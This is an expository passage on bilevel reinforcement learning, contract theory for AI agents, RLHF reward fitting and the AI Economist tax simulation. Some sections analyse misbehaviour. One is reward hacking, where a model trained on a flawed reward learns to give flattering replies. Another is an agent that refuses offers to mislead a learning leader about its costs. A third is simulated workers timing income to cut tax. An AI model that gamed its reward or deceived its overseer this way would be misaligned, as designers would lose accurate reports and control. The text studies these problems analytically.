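The last step is to find how x changes the agent's values. At the optimum, a small change in the agent's own policy has no first-order effect on its total, so the leader can hold the policy fixed and add up the discounted changes in reward along the agent's path. If x is a fine for entering one cell of a grid, raising it by one unit lowers Q(s, a) by the expected number of discounted visits to that cell after action a. The fine discourages an action to the extent that it leads to that cell more often than the agent's other actions do. (If x also alters the chances of moving between states, the formula has an extra term.)

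When x affects only the rewards, the agent's original reward function does not appear in the formula. Zhang and Parkes's leader had to infer that function from behaviour, but a gradient method needs only enough information for the next small step. The leader must know λ, the agent's discount factor and how its own payoff depends on the agent's behaviour, and it must observe samples of that behaviour.

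### What the leader has to observe

Thoma and colleagues let the follower train with any algorithm that gets close enough to the best response, and the leader sees only the resulting trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Estimating the advantage still requires comparing what happens after different actions in the same state, so their analysis assumes that the leader can request a trajectory starting from any state and action. A company could do this with a simulator, but a regulator watching a deployed system usually could not.

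*Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by rewriting the effect through the agent's response as a covariance. In each state, the effect equals 1/λ times the covariance, over the agent's possible actions, between how good an action is for the leader and how much x raises that action's value to the agent. In the path example, the covariance is 1.5 × p(1 − p), which gives the same slope as before. The leader can estimate the covariance from ordinary trajectories, without restarting the agent. The method assumes that the leader can read the agent's policy and value estimates directly, though Kudo and colleagues argue that the leader could often infer these from behaviour.

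One test game shows how a leader loses by ignoring how the agent responds. In each round the agent may pass through a state A, and the leader receives a reward of 1 whenever it does. At A the leader picks one of two actions. The first gives the agent a reward of 2 but delays the next round, and the second gives it −1 and starts the next round at once. The leader would like to use the second action as often as possible without driving the agent away. A leader that followed only the direct effect used the first action 40 per cent of the time, and the agent then passed through A in only 47 per cent of rounds. A leader that followed the full hypergradient used the first action 53 per cent of the time, and the agent passed through A in nearly every round. In another test, the leader adjusted a building's insulation and airflow while the follower ran the heating. The two had similar goals, and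 following only the direct effect brought steady but slower improvement.

### The Four-Rooms experiment

Thoma and colleagues tested their method, hyper policy gradient descent (HPGD), on a grid of four connected rooms. The agent starts in a fixed cell and must reach one of two equally likely goals. It knows which goal applies, but the leader must set the same fines for both. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and is otherwise random. Reaching the goal earns the agent a reward of 1, and a discount factor of 0.99 makes shorter routes worth more.

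The leader receives a reward of 1 when the agent passes through a marked cell in the bottom-left room. It can steer the agent there by attaching fines to moves, as rewards between −0.2 and 0. When the agent reaches its goal, the leader's reward is reduced in proportion to the total of all the fines it has set. For one goal, the shortest route already runs through the bottom-left room, so small fines are enough. For the other, the leader has to block the shortest route completely, and fines too small to do so reduce its reward without diverting the agent. The leader can therefore get stuck at a poor solution with fines at or near zero, as in the path example.

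The experiment compared HPGD with two baselines. Adaptive model design (AMD), an earlier method, computes the exact hypergradient but needs complete access to the agent's MDP. A zeroth-order method needs the least information. It changes the fines slightly and compares the leader's payoffs, but must observe the agent's response twice for every step. The table shows the leader's average payoff over ten runs at each setting.

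| λ | Weight on the cost of fines | HPGD | AMD | Zeroth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.003 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.003 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 0.003 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 0.005 | 3 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

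Thoma and colleagues highlight the setting in the first row, where HPGD left the poor solution after about 5,000 steps, used its whole budget of fines and blocked the short route to the harder goal. AMD used 38 per cent of the budget and the zeroth-order method 26 per cent, and both steered the agent only when it was heading for the easier goal.

They acknowledge that they chose this setting to show that HPGD can escape a poor solution, and that the three methods perform about equally in most cases. HPGD is far ahead in two of the nine settings, and AMD beats it by smaller amounts in five. HPGD probably wins those two because noise in its estimates can move the fines away from a poor solution where an exact method would get stuck. This is partly luck, and HPGD's standard error of 0.088 in the first row suggests that its ten runs ended at quite different solutions, while the exact method's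 standard error there was zero to three decimal places.

Thoma and colleagues prove that HPGD approaches a stationary point, a setting at which the hypergradient is zero. The bound on the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps, provided the follower's errors shrink at a matching rate. This guarantee does not rule out the trap, because a stationary point can be much worse than the best solution. Since the exact bonus problem is NP-hard, probably no fast method always finds the best solution.

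Kudo and colleagues reran a version of the experiment on 104 cells, with batches of only 100 trajectories, and their method did best at all three values of λ. At λ = 0.001, HPGD without the special trajectories got stuck at zero fines. With so little entropy, the agent rarely tries different actions in the same state, so the data contain few of the comparisons HPGD needs. HPGD then estimates the agent's response poorly, and the cost of fines dominates. This suggests that HPGD's success in the first row depended on the leader's access to the agent.

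### Second derivatives, penalties and side payments

There is an older way to find how the follower responds, which does not need the softmax formula. At a best response, the slope of the follower's objective F with respect to its own choice is zero, and it must remain zero after a small change in x. For a follower with a single choice a, this implies

> da/dx = −(∂²F/∂a∂x) / (∂²F/∂a²).

In the tax example, F = 10a − a²/2 − xa, so both second derivatives are −1 and da/dx = −1. This agrees with the best response a = 10 − x.

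*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to trained policies. A policy has many parameters, so instead of dividing by a number, the leader has to invert a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. With a million parameters, the matrix has a trillion entries. The leader also needs derivatives with respect to the follower's internal parameters, which it can realistically get if it trains the follower itself but not if the follower belongs to another firm. The paper assumes that the best response is unique, and its convergence proof assumes exact derivatives, which a real leader would have to estimate.

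The penalty method avoids second derivatives. Shen, Yang and Chen (2025), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, have the leader choose the reward parameters together with a candidate policy for the follower. They subtract from the leader's objective a penalty proportional to how much the follower would lose by adopting the candidate instead of its best response. If the penalty weight is too low, the leader may rely on behaviour the follower won't adopt. Suppose the leader in the path example can offer a bonus of only 0.8, so the agent would lose 0.2 by taking the compromise. With a penalty weight of 5, the leader scores the compromise at 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 and prefers it to the favourite path, which scores 2, although a perfectly optimising agent would refuse the compromise. With a weight of 10, the compromise scores only 1.5, and the leader correctly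 settles for the favourite path. Shen and colleagues prove that a large enough weight makes the follower's loss as small as the leader wants, but a larger weight also means more steps.

At every step this leader needs a nearly optimal policy for the follower's current problem and must be able to evaluate its own candidate policy under the follower's rewards, so in practice it has to simulate the follower. In ten random games with 100 states, the method earned the leader more than a procedure in which each side improved its own payoff.

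Neither method is designed for an agent with several equally good policies. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) allows for ties, but assumes that followers break them in the leader's favour. The leader makes side payments to several followers, each of which solves its own MDP and ignores the others. The leader knows the followers' MDPs and cares about their combined behaviour.

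In their small example, a payment of 1 redirects the first agent and a payment of 2 redirects the second. The leader gets 5 if either agent changes course and 6 if both do, before subtracting the payments. Its best choice is to pay only the first agent, which leaves it with 4. Paying only the second leaves 3. Paying both also leaves 3, because redirecting the second agent as well adds 1 but requires a payment of 2. All three choices are stationary points, as is paying nothing. The payoff of 4 also assumes that the first agent, which is indifferent at a payment of exactly 1, chooses what the leader prefers. If both agents instead follow the softmax formula with a temperature of 0.05, the first changes course only half the time at that payment, and the leader's expected payoff falls from 4 to 1.5.

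Wei and colleagues also simulated two robots on a grid of 36 cells. Each robot preferred a goal worth 10 to others worth 8, and the leader wanted both to end at the lesser goals. The algorithm began with payments of 2 to each robot in every run, but with different starting policies:

| Starting policies | Final payments | Leader's payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot's own best response | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.07 |
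| One favourable to the leader, one not | 3.23 and 0.51 | 1.75 |
| Both favourable to the leader | 3.23 and 4.36 | 8.94 |

The most natural starting point, with the robots doing what suited them, gave the worst result. The payments were achieving little there, so the algorithm reduced them when it should have raised them. A leader using any of these gradient methods therefore has good reason to try several starting points.

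### Human feedback, where the leader writes the whole reward

So far the leader has added to a reward the follower already had, but in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the designers write the entire reward. People compare pairs of a program's attempts at a task, and the designers fit a reward function r with parameters x to these comparisons. The program then learns a policy that earns as much of this reward as possible.

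The usual statistical model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns rewards into predicted choices. If the fitted reward gives two attempts totals of R₀ and R₁, it predicts that people prefer the first with probability

> exp(R₀) / (exp(R₀) + exp(R₁)).

Totals of 2 and 1, for example, imply that people choose the first attempt 73 per cent of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues write the designers' problem in two levels:

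The problem is to choose reward parameters x that maximise the expected log-probability the model assigns to people's choices between pairs of attempts drawn from π\*, the policy that maximises the expected total reward under x.

The reward parameters affect both the predictions and the policy that produces the attempts. In the usual procedure, designers train a policy, collect comparisons of its attempts, refit the reward and repeat. Each refit treats the comparisons as fixed data, even though changing the reward changes the policy and therefore the attempts people will see next. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that ignoring this effect gives the designers the wrong objective. Their correction adds a term to the gradient for how the policy responds to the reward, and they point out that the same term matters to "a regulatory body or central planner" that steers a policy through its reward.

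Taken literally, though, the formula measures how predictable people's choices are, not how well the program behaves. If the program's work is always equally good, people choose between two attempts at random, and the score, an expected log-probability, cannot exceed log ½, about −0.69. If its work is excellent half the time and terrible the other half, many comparisons are easy, and the score can approach −0.35. PARL's general form avoids this by letting the designers judge the program with a separate measure.

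They tested PARL on simulated robots, replacing the human judges with programs that ranked attempts by a known true reward and were designed to make occasional mistakes. PARL reached near-ideal performance with up to 63 per cent fewer samples than earlier methods. Shen and colleagues ran a similar test on three Atari games, using the game score to generate the preferences. Their penalty method matched the standard procedure's final score on one game, with steadier training, and beat it on the other two. Because the preferences in both tests came from a reward that the experimenters knew, the results give little evidence of how the methods would work with people whose judgements are inconsistent or easy to mislead.

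For a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is a reply. The usual penalty for straying from a reference version of the model has much the same effect as a reward for entropy. If λ is its weight, the best response gives each reply a probability proportional to

> (its probability under the reference model) × exp(r/λ).

Because this formula gives the best response exactly, designers can invert it to calculate the reward for which a given policy would be optimal. Shen and colleagues show that putting that reward into the Bradley-Terry model makes the two-level problem nearly the same as direct preference optimisation, a method that fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. Unlike the two-level problem, direct preference optimisation learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it again leaves out the policy's effect on the data.

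### Reward hacking as a best response

Researchers call it reward hacking when a program exploits errors in its reward. In the leader-follower model, reward hacking is the follower's best response to a mistaken reward.

Suppose a language model can give a useful reply, truly worth 1, or a flattering one, truly worth 0. The reference model flatters 10 per cent of the time. The fitted reward scores useful replies correctly at 1 but wrongly gives flattering ones 2. The formula above then gives:

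| Weight λ on staying close to the reference | Flattering replies | Average fitted reward | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before training | 10% | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 23% | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | more than 99.9% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

As λ falls, the fitted reward rises and the true worth drops. Designers who watched only the fitted reward would think training was going well. A better training algorithm would not help, because the policy in each row is already the exact optimum for its λ.

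New comparisons can reveal the mistake, but how much they help depends on the policy that generates the replies. Only 18 per cent of pairs drawn from the reference model contain one useful reply and one flattering one. At λ = 0.5 about half do, so people have many chances to show that they prefer the useful reply. At λ = 0.1 almost every pair consists of two flattering replies, and comparing them can't reveal that both are overrated. Designers who want to correct the reward this way therefore need to collect comparisons before the policy produces almost nothing but flattering replies.

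Chakraborty and colleagues looked for reward hacking in a simulated task where a robot arm has to open a door. After 500,000 steps of training, the arm trained with PARL opened the door, while the arm trained with PEBBLE, an earlier method, got stuck. They take this as evidence that modelling the policy's effect on the data protects against hacking. The evidence is thin because it comes from a picture of one task at one stage of training. The PEBBLE arm may have learned to collect the fitted reward without opening the door, or it may have learned more slowly.

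## Contracts for an agent whose actions or preferences are hidden

A leader can reward an action only if it sees the action. A company that hires an AI agent to repair a program may learn whether the program runs but not how carefully the agent tested it, so the company has to base payment on whether the program runs.

Suppose careful work costs the agent 2 and raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8, and success is worth 10 to the leader. The leader pays b for success and nothing for failure. The agent then expects 0.8b − 2 if it makes the effort and 0.2b if it doesn't, so it makes the effort when

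> 0.8b − 2 ≥ 0.2b, which means b ≥ 2/0.6, or about 3.33.

At that payment the leader pays 2.67 on average and keeps 8 − 2.67 = 5.33. If it could see effort, it would pay 2 for the effort and keep 6. The agent gets the difference of 0.67, which economists call its rent. The rent equals what an idle agent would collect by luck on average, 0.2 × 3.33, because the leader has to make the agent at least as well off working as idling.

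The rent would disappear if the leader could charge for failure. With a payment of 2.67 for success and a charge of 0.67 for failure, effort would still be worthwhile, the agent would receive 2 on average, and the leader would keep 6. Contract theory usually rules out such charges by assuming limited liability, which fits an agent with no money of its own.

Rent can also make the leader give up effort that is worth more than it costs. If success were worth only 4, effort would add 2.4 in value at a cost of 2. But the leader would have to pay 2.67 on average to induce that effort, so it does better to offer nothing and let the agent idle.

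### A contract in every state

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) extends this model to MDPs. In each state, the leader offers a contract that specifies a non-negative payment b(o) for each possible outcome o. The agent sees the contract and picks an action that the leader can't see. The action determines the probability of each outcome, and the next state depends on the outcome. If action a in state s leads to outcome o, the agent receives r(s, a) + b(o) and the leader receives rᴾ(s, o) − b(o). Every payment therefore reduces the leader's own reward, unlike payments from a fixed bonus budget.

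The payment that the agent needs now depends on what it expects to earn later. Ivanov and colleagues deal with this by alternating between the two sides:

1. Hold the leader's contracts fixed and find the agent's best policy. The policy must include a response to any contract the leader might offer in the current state, and the agent assumes that the leader will keep to its present contracts in later states.
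2. Hold the agent's policy fixed and find the leader's best contracts against it.
3. Repeat until the contracts stop changing.

Each half of the procedure is an ordinary MDP, so standard reinforcement learning can solve it. If the process ends after T steps, the procedure reaches an equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. Only the immediate payment matters at the last step, so the first round gets that step's contracts right. In the next round the agent anticipates those contracts correctly, which makes the contracts one step earlier right, and so on back to the first step. Ivanov and colleagues also claim that every round brings the leader's value estimates closer to their final values, but their proof wrongly treats an operation that involves taking a maximum as linear, so the T + 1 bound is safer to rely on.

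The argument works only if the process has a last step. Ivanov and colleagues give an example without one, in which the procedure never settles. There are two states, and the leader earns 1.5 whenever the process switches between them. In one state, effort costs the agent 1 and raises the probability of a switch from 0.1 to 0.9. (Effort in the other state costs 2, which the leader never finds worth paying for.) An agent that expects no later payments will make the effort for 1.25 per switch, so the leader offers 1.25. But an agent that expects this offer on every visit has a reason to stay in that state, and it now wants 1.65 per switch. That is more than the leader earns from a switch, so the leader withdraws the offer. The agent then expects no later payments, 1.25 looks sufficient again, and the cycle repeats.

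The cheapest contract leaves the agent indifferent, so ties are again a problem when contracts are learned. Ivanov and colleagues measured the effect on random decision trees. They trained the leader with access to the agent's value estimates, then tested it against an agent that optimised exactly. The leader came within 1 to 2 per cent of its best possible payoff, although it picked the best action to encourage in only about 90 per cent of states. They suggest that the errors were mostly in states that the agent seldom reached or that mattered little.

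For cases where errors do more damage, they propose a small extra payment, called nudging. In the example that opened this section, raising the payment from 3.33 to 3.40 costs the leader about 0.05 on average and makes the agent 0.04 better off working than idling. The extra payment has to be larger when results are weaker evidence of effort. If effort raised the chance of success only from 0.7 to 0.8, the same advantage would require an extra 0.40 per success, at an average cost of 0.32.

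### What the leader loses by giving up threats

The alternating procedure finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the leader's contracts are optimal from every state onward. A Stackelberg leader with full commitment fixes all its contracts at the start and can gain by including some that it would later want to change.

Ivanov and colleagues show this with a two-step process. At each step, effort costs the agent 0.8 and raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.1 to 0.9. A good outcome is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the leader. A payment of 1 per good outcome is just enough to induce effort, so the leader earns 0.5 per step, or 1 in total. The agent's rent is 0.1 per step.

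If the leader commits to paying nothing at the second step when the first goes badly, the agent stands to lose its second rent, so a payment of 0.9 is enough to induce effort at the first step. Ivanov and colleagues put the leader's payoff at 1.04, counting the second step as worth nothing after a bad start. But even an idle agent succeeds there one time in ten, and including that raises the payoff to 1.06. The agent's total falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so their combined payoff falls slightly.

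They lose because the leader sometimes has to carry out its threat. Even when the agent makes the effort, the first step goes badly one time in ten. The leader would then earn 0.5 by offering the usual contract but only 0.16 by carrying out the threat. If it could change its mind, it would offer the contract, and an agent that foresaw this would ignore the threat.

This is one reason why Ivanov and colleagues aim for the subgame-perfect solution. Another is that learning agents make mistakes, some of them deliberately to explore, and under a threat each mistake can cost both sides money. The subgame-perfect solution is also easier to learn. To find a good Stackelberg commitment by trial and error, the leader has to wait for the agent to learn its response to each candidate before it can tell how good that candidate is.

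In the example, the leader loses about 5 per cent of its payoff by giving up threats. The loss could be larger in a longer process, where the agent would have more future rent to lose. But Ivanov and colleagues prove that the two solutions coincide when the leader can see the agent's actions, so giving up threats then causes no loss. In that case the agent earns no rent, as in the earlier path example, and the leader has nothing to withhold.

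### Paying two agents to cooperate

With several agents, the leader also has to consider which equilibrium they reach. Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the leader pays each agent 1 when both cooperate, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too, and learning agents may end up there. If the leader also promises 1 to a lone cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting whatever the other agent does. The leader doesn't have to make this extra payment as long as both cooperate.

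Ivanov and colleagues required their contracts to have this property and tested them on the Coin Game, a standard simulation of a social dilemma. A red and a blue player collect coins for 50 steps on a grid of 49 cells. A player earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour. Selfish players take both kinds, although they would earn more in total if each left the other's coins alone. The leader recommends a move to each player and pays the player for following the advice. It aims first to maximise the players' total reward and second to pay as little as possible.

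During training, the players' total reward matched that of fully cooperative players, and the payments came to just over 30 per cent of it. Ivanov and colleagues then trained new players from scratch under the leader's contracts, with similar results. The new players followed the recommendations in 80 to 90 per cent of states, and on average they earned about as much as they would have by always following them. When the researchers instead paid out the same share of the total reward at a constant rate, the total reward was much lower, because this paid too much in some states and too little in others.

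These results are good for a game of this size, but the leader sees every move in the multi-agent version, so they are not evidence about hidden actions. The leader also values each unit of the players' reward ten times as much as each unit it pays, so the test doesn't show how the method would work for a leader on a tight budget. On a smaller grid, the leader needed a form of nudging to do well.

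### What the agent knows about itself

So far the leader has known what effort costs the agent but not whether the agent made the effort. Suppose instead that the leader can see effort but doesn't know its cost, which is equally likely to be 1 or 2. If the leader offers to reimburse whichever of these costs the agent reports, an agent with a cost of 1 will report 2 and keep the difference.

The leader could replace this rule with one that pays 2 for effort whatever the agent reports. Payments would stay the same, and no agent would have a reason to lie. Any rule can be replaced in this way. The leader works out which report each type of agent would find most profitable, then writes a new rule that gives an honest agent of that type the deal it would have obtained with that report. Lying can't get the agent a better deal, because every deal under the new rule was already available under the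 old one. Economists call this the revelation principle. It means a leader looking for the best rule need consider only rules under which honesty is optimal, which in many cases turns a bilevel problem into a linear program.

The leader still has to pay for honest reports. In the example, it could offer only 1 for effort, but an agent with the higher cost would then refuse. With success worth 10 and the same chances as before, the leader would average 4.5 by offering 1, compared with 6 by paying everyone 2. It therefore does better to pay 2, which leaves the low-cost agent a rent of 1. The agent earns this rent because its cost is hidden, whereas the earlier rent came from hidden actions.

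### An agent that plans ahead while the leader learns

To write the best honest rule, the leader has to know what each type of agent wants. If it learns this from the agent's behaviour, the agent can mislead it. Suppose the agent's cost is always 1 and the leader, who doesn't know this, offers 1.5. The agent would gain 0.5 by accepting, but refusing may convince the leader that the agent's cost is 2, which would earn the agent an extra 0.5 in every later round. If the agent discounts each round by a factor of 0.9, those later gains are worth 4.5 today, so it refuses. Zhang and Parkes's method would learn the wrong cost from such an agent.

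Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, deal with this by making the leader slow to react. If the leader waits 21 rounds before using what it has seen, the later gains in the example shrink to about 0.49. That is less than the 0.5 the agent gives up by refusing, so it accepts. In general, a delay of ℓ rounds limits the agent's gain from misbehaving to an amount proportional to

> γ^ℓ / (1 − γ),

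where γ is the agent's discount factor. The leader in their model doesn't know γ, so it uses delays that grow slowly with the total number of rounds.

In each round of this model, the agent's type is drawn at random from a finite set. The leader announces a rule that assigns a lottery over its own actions to each type the agent might report. The agent reports a type, sees the leader's action and then takes a hidden action. The leader sees only the report, the outcome and its own reward, while the agent knows both sides' rewards and the leader's learning algorithm. Contracts are a special case in which the leader's actions are the contracts it can offer.

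The leader begins by learning the agent's preferences. Each report is in effect a choice between lotteries, so by choosing the lotteries well the leader can repeatedly halve the set of preferences the agent might have. Because the agent's type varies from round to round, the leader must also work out which answers came from the same type. It then considers only rules that would make honesty strictly optimal under every set of preferences still consistent with the answers. Among these, it chooses the rule whose payoff could be highest given its data so far, keeps it for a block of rounds to maintain the delay, and then updates.

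Wu, Zhong and Yang measure the result by regret, which is how far the leader's total over T rounds falls short of what the best honest rule would earn against an agent that cares only about the current round. They prove that expected regret is at most

> C √T (log T)³

once T is large enough. The average shortfall per round therefore approaches zero. Wu, Zhong and Yang contrast this with earlier work on general contracts, in which the agent makes no reports and regret grows almost in proportion to T.

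The bound is of little practical use at ordinary scales. For a million rounds, √T (log T)³ is about 2.6 million, so even if C were 1, the bound would allow an average loss of more than 2 per round. C also grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and the paper has no experiments to show whether the algorithm does better than its guarantee.

The proof also requires a finite number of types and actions, with types drawn independently from a fixed distribution that gives every type a positive probability. No two types may have the same or exactly opposite preferences, and the agent must always have a single best hidden action.

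The assumption most likely to fail for an AI agent is that the agent discounts the future. Wu, Zhong and Yang defend it with the example of online advertising, where sellers are more patient than buyers. But designers can make a program as patient as they like. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent in the example would hold out unless the leader waited 458 rounds, and no delay would deter an agent that didn't discount at all. Designers may also be able to make an agent less patient. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models a personal AI agent whose discount factor depends on how far its identity continues over time. The contracts in that model also cover the agent's length of service, memory and reputation. An agent that never benefits from the leader's later offers has no reason to hold out for them.

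### Language models under contract

The agents in these models are either assumed to optimise or trained on a reward that includes the payment. A language model has usually finished training before anyone offers it a contract, so a prompt that promises it 3.33 for success may not affect its effort. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it, and proposes measuring how strongly an agent responds before assuming that it responds optimally.

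*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) comes closest to testing the theory. It uses linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of the value it produces. (The payment of 3.33 for a success worth 10 is a share of one third.) In one experiment, the leader chose among 21 possible shares for work on mathematics problems, and the hidden choice involved two versions of the language model Llama 3.2, with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. After 3,000 episodes, the leader settled on a share close to the theoretical optimum, and a different pair of models gave similar results. But the experimenters had already trained the agent to give its best response and then frozen it. The result therefore shows that a leader can find a good contract for an agent that behaves as the theory assumes, but not whether an ordinary language model behaves that way.

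Other experiments let language models play both parts. According to *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), Kirshner and colleagues (2025) had models acting as principals choose among incentive, trust and bonus contracts, while models acting as agents chose how much costly effort to make. The principals preferred enforceable incentives to trust, and more deliberation brought behaviour closer to the theoretical equilibrium. The models may have been weighing the payoffs, or they may have recognised a textbook problem and worked out the textbook answer. In an earlier simulated online shopping task by Phelps and Ranson (2023), a model's alignment training could override the preference of the user it was supposed to serve, so the experiment's payoffs were not the only influence on its choices.

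None of these results shows whether an ordinary language model starts to make an effort at the payment the theory predicts. A direct test would give the model a reason to avoid effort, set payments above and below the predicted threshold, and check whether its hidden effort changes. There is still no good evidence of this kind, so the predictions about rent and minimum payments remain untested for the agents that companies are most likely to use.

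## A tax planner facing a population of learning workers

A government that taxes income can see what people earn, but not how skilled they are or how hard they work. If it raises the tax on high incomes, it has more to share out, but skilled people have less reason to work. It also has to publish one tax schedule for everybody rather than write a separate contract for each worker. Researchers have built simulated economies in which programs play both the workers and the government, or "social planner".

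*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) used reinforcement learning to train a tax planner facing a population of learning workers. A revised paper with the same title (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) tested the method in more settings. All the evidence in this area comes from simulation, apart from one set of experiments with people.

### The formula to beat

The planner's main rival is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. Suppose the government slightly raises the tax rate on the slice of income around some level z. Everyone who earns more than z pays a little more. If the government values a coin in their hands at G, and a coin shared out among everybody at 1, it gains 1 − G for each extra coin it collects. But people who earn about z now keep less of each extra coin, so they earn less and pay less tax. At the best rate the gain and the loss balance,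 which gives

> τ(z) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

Here a is high when many people earn about z and few earn more. The elasticity e is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep rises by 1 per cent. With G = 0.2 and a = 2, the best rate is 50 per cent if e is 0.4, 31 per cent if e is 0.87, and 12 per cent if e is 3.

The formula assumes that people decide once how much to work and that one person's decision doesn't affect another's income. Zheng and colleagues first tested their planner in an economy that meets these assumptions. It had 100 workers who chose only their hours. Their disutility from work was proportional to hours to the power 3.5, which makes e equal to 1/2.5, or 0.4. The trained planner's tax rates and welfare closely matched those from the formula, which shows that the training can find the right answer in a case where economists already know it.

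### Wood, stone and houses

The main simulation is a grid on which four workers, or ten in some runs, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house uses one unit of each material and earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Every action costs labour: 0.21 units for a move, 0.05 for a trade and 2.1 for a house. A worker with C coins and total labour L has utility

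> (C^0.77 − 1)/0.77 − L,

so an extra coin is worth about 0.35 to a worker with 100 coins and 0.20 to one with 1,000.

Each run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, in increments of five percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. At the end of the year, it collects the tax and shares it out equally. The planner sees coins, incomes and trades, but not the workers' skill.

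A tax discourages work by reducing what a worker gains from it. For example, a worker with 1,000 coins and the materials for a house can earn 20 more coins by building it. Without tax, those 20 coins are worth about 4.1 units of labour to the worker, more than the 2.1 units that building takes. At a tax rate of 80 per cent, the worker keeps 4 coins and gets back another 4 because the tax is split equally among four workers. Those 8 coins are worth only 1.6 units, so the worker doesn't build. In a real country nobody gets back a quarter of their own tax, so the same rate would discourage people more.

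The trained workers specialised without instruction. Those with little building skill gathered and sold materials, while the most skilled bought materials and built.

### Training the workers before the planner

If both sides start learning together, the planner sets wild rates and the workers, who have not yet learned to earn much, find that effort doesn't pay. They may then learn to do nothing, and the planner learns only how to tax idle workers. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by staging the training:

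1. The workers train without taxes. The researchers phase in the cost of labour, because most actions cost labour, few earn anything, and a beginner who paid the full cost would learn to stand still.
2. Taxes begin with a maximum rate of 10 per cent, which rises to 100. A large entropy bonus keeps the planner's choices close to random, so the workers meet many different schedules.
3. The entropy bonus shrinks and the planner starts to optimise, while the workers go on learning. The second and third stages together take a billion steps.

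The workers' neural network takes the current tax rates as an input. By the third stage it has learned to respond to a wide range of rates, so the planner can try a new rate and see the workers' reaction within the same run, without calculating a hypergradient. These reactions may not be best responses, however, so the reliability of the welfare figures depends on how well the workers were trained.

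### The gain over Saez, and where it came from

The planner's usual objective was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same amount. In 2020 the planner scored 16 per cent higher on this measure than the Saez formula, the next best method. Zheng and colleagues report that the planner produced 47 per cent more equality and 11 per cent less productivity than having no tax.

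The lead shrank in later tests. In 2021 it was 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten. On a different objective, an average of the workers' utilities that gives more weight to those with lower incomes, it was 8 per cent with four workers and 2 per cent with ten.

Part of the change may come from a fairer comparison. The 2020 paper estimated the elasticity by regression, as an economist would with real tax data. The 2021 version tried many elasticities and used the one that worked best in the formula. Regression put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula did best with a value near 3. In the earlier example, these values give tax rates of 31 and 12 per cent respectively.

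The gap arises largely because the workers trade with one another. When the planner raises the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled worker builds less and buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the poorest workers lose income even though they never earn enough to pay that rate. The usual definition of elasticity leaves this effect out. The planner does have an advantage over Saez in this economy, but it depends on how closely the workers' incomes are linked. An economy with four workers and one main buyer probably exaggerates that link.

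The planner's schedules look odd. In the four-worker world, it set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and low rates on incomes above and below that range. Zheng and colleagues say they can't give an intuitive explanation for such schedules, which would be a serious problem for a government that has to defend its tax rates in public.

### Workers who learned to time their income

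High earners among the trained workers in the simulation also learned to pay less tax by alternating between years of high and low income. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 20 per cent on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 in each of two years pays 100 in total. One who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 50 + 20 = 70.

Shifting income between tax periods saves tax only where the rate falls as income rises. Both the Saez schedule and the planner's had income ranges where this happened, and workers exploited both. Zheng and colleagues did not see workers shift income under the US federal schedule, where rates always rise with income. The planner kept its lead because it had trained against workers who shifted their income. Averaging income over several years would remove the opportunity, but the planner could only change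 rates.

### The same taxes with people

Zheng and colleagues also paid people in the United States to play the game in groups of four through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. In one batch, 58 people played 57 episodes, and in another, 57 people played 68 episodes. Each person received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility in the game. They played under four conditions in random order: a fixed tax schedule taken from a trained planner, the Saez rates, the US federal rates and no tax.

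On equality times productivity, the planner's schedule did significantly better than no tax but only about as well as the Saez formula, so its 16 per cent lead did not carry over to people. On the measure that favours poorer players, it beat all three alternatives in the second batch. A schedule learned entirely from programs therefore did at least as well with people as the Saez formula.

The lead was unlikely to carry over to people, because the researchers had to remove trading after finding none of their interfaces for it usable. Removing trading also removed the main reason the formula had performed poorly in the simulation. The researchers made moving and gathering free, and divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three because people earned less than the programs. Unlike the trained programs, people also blocked one another's access to materials.

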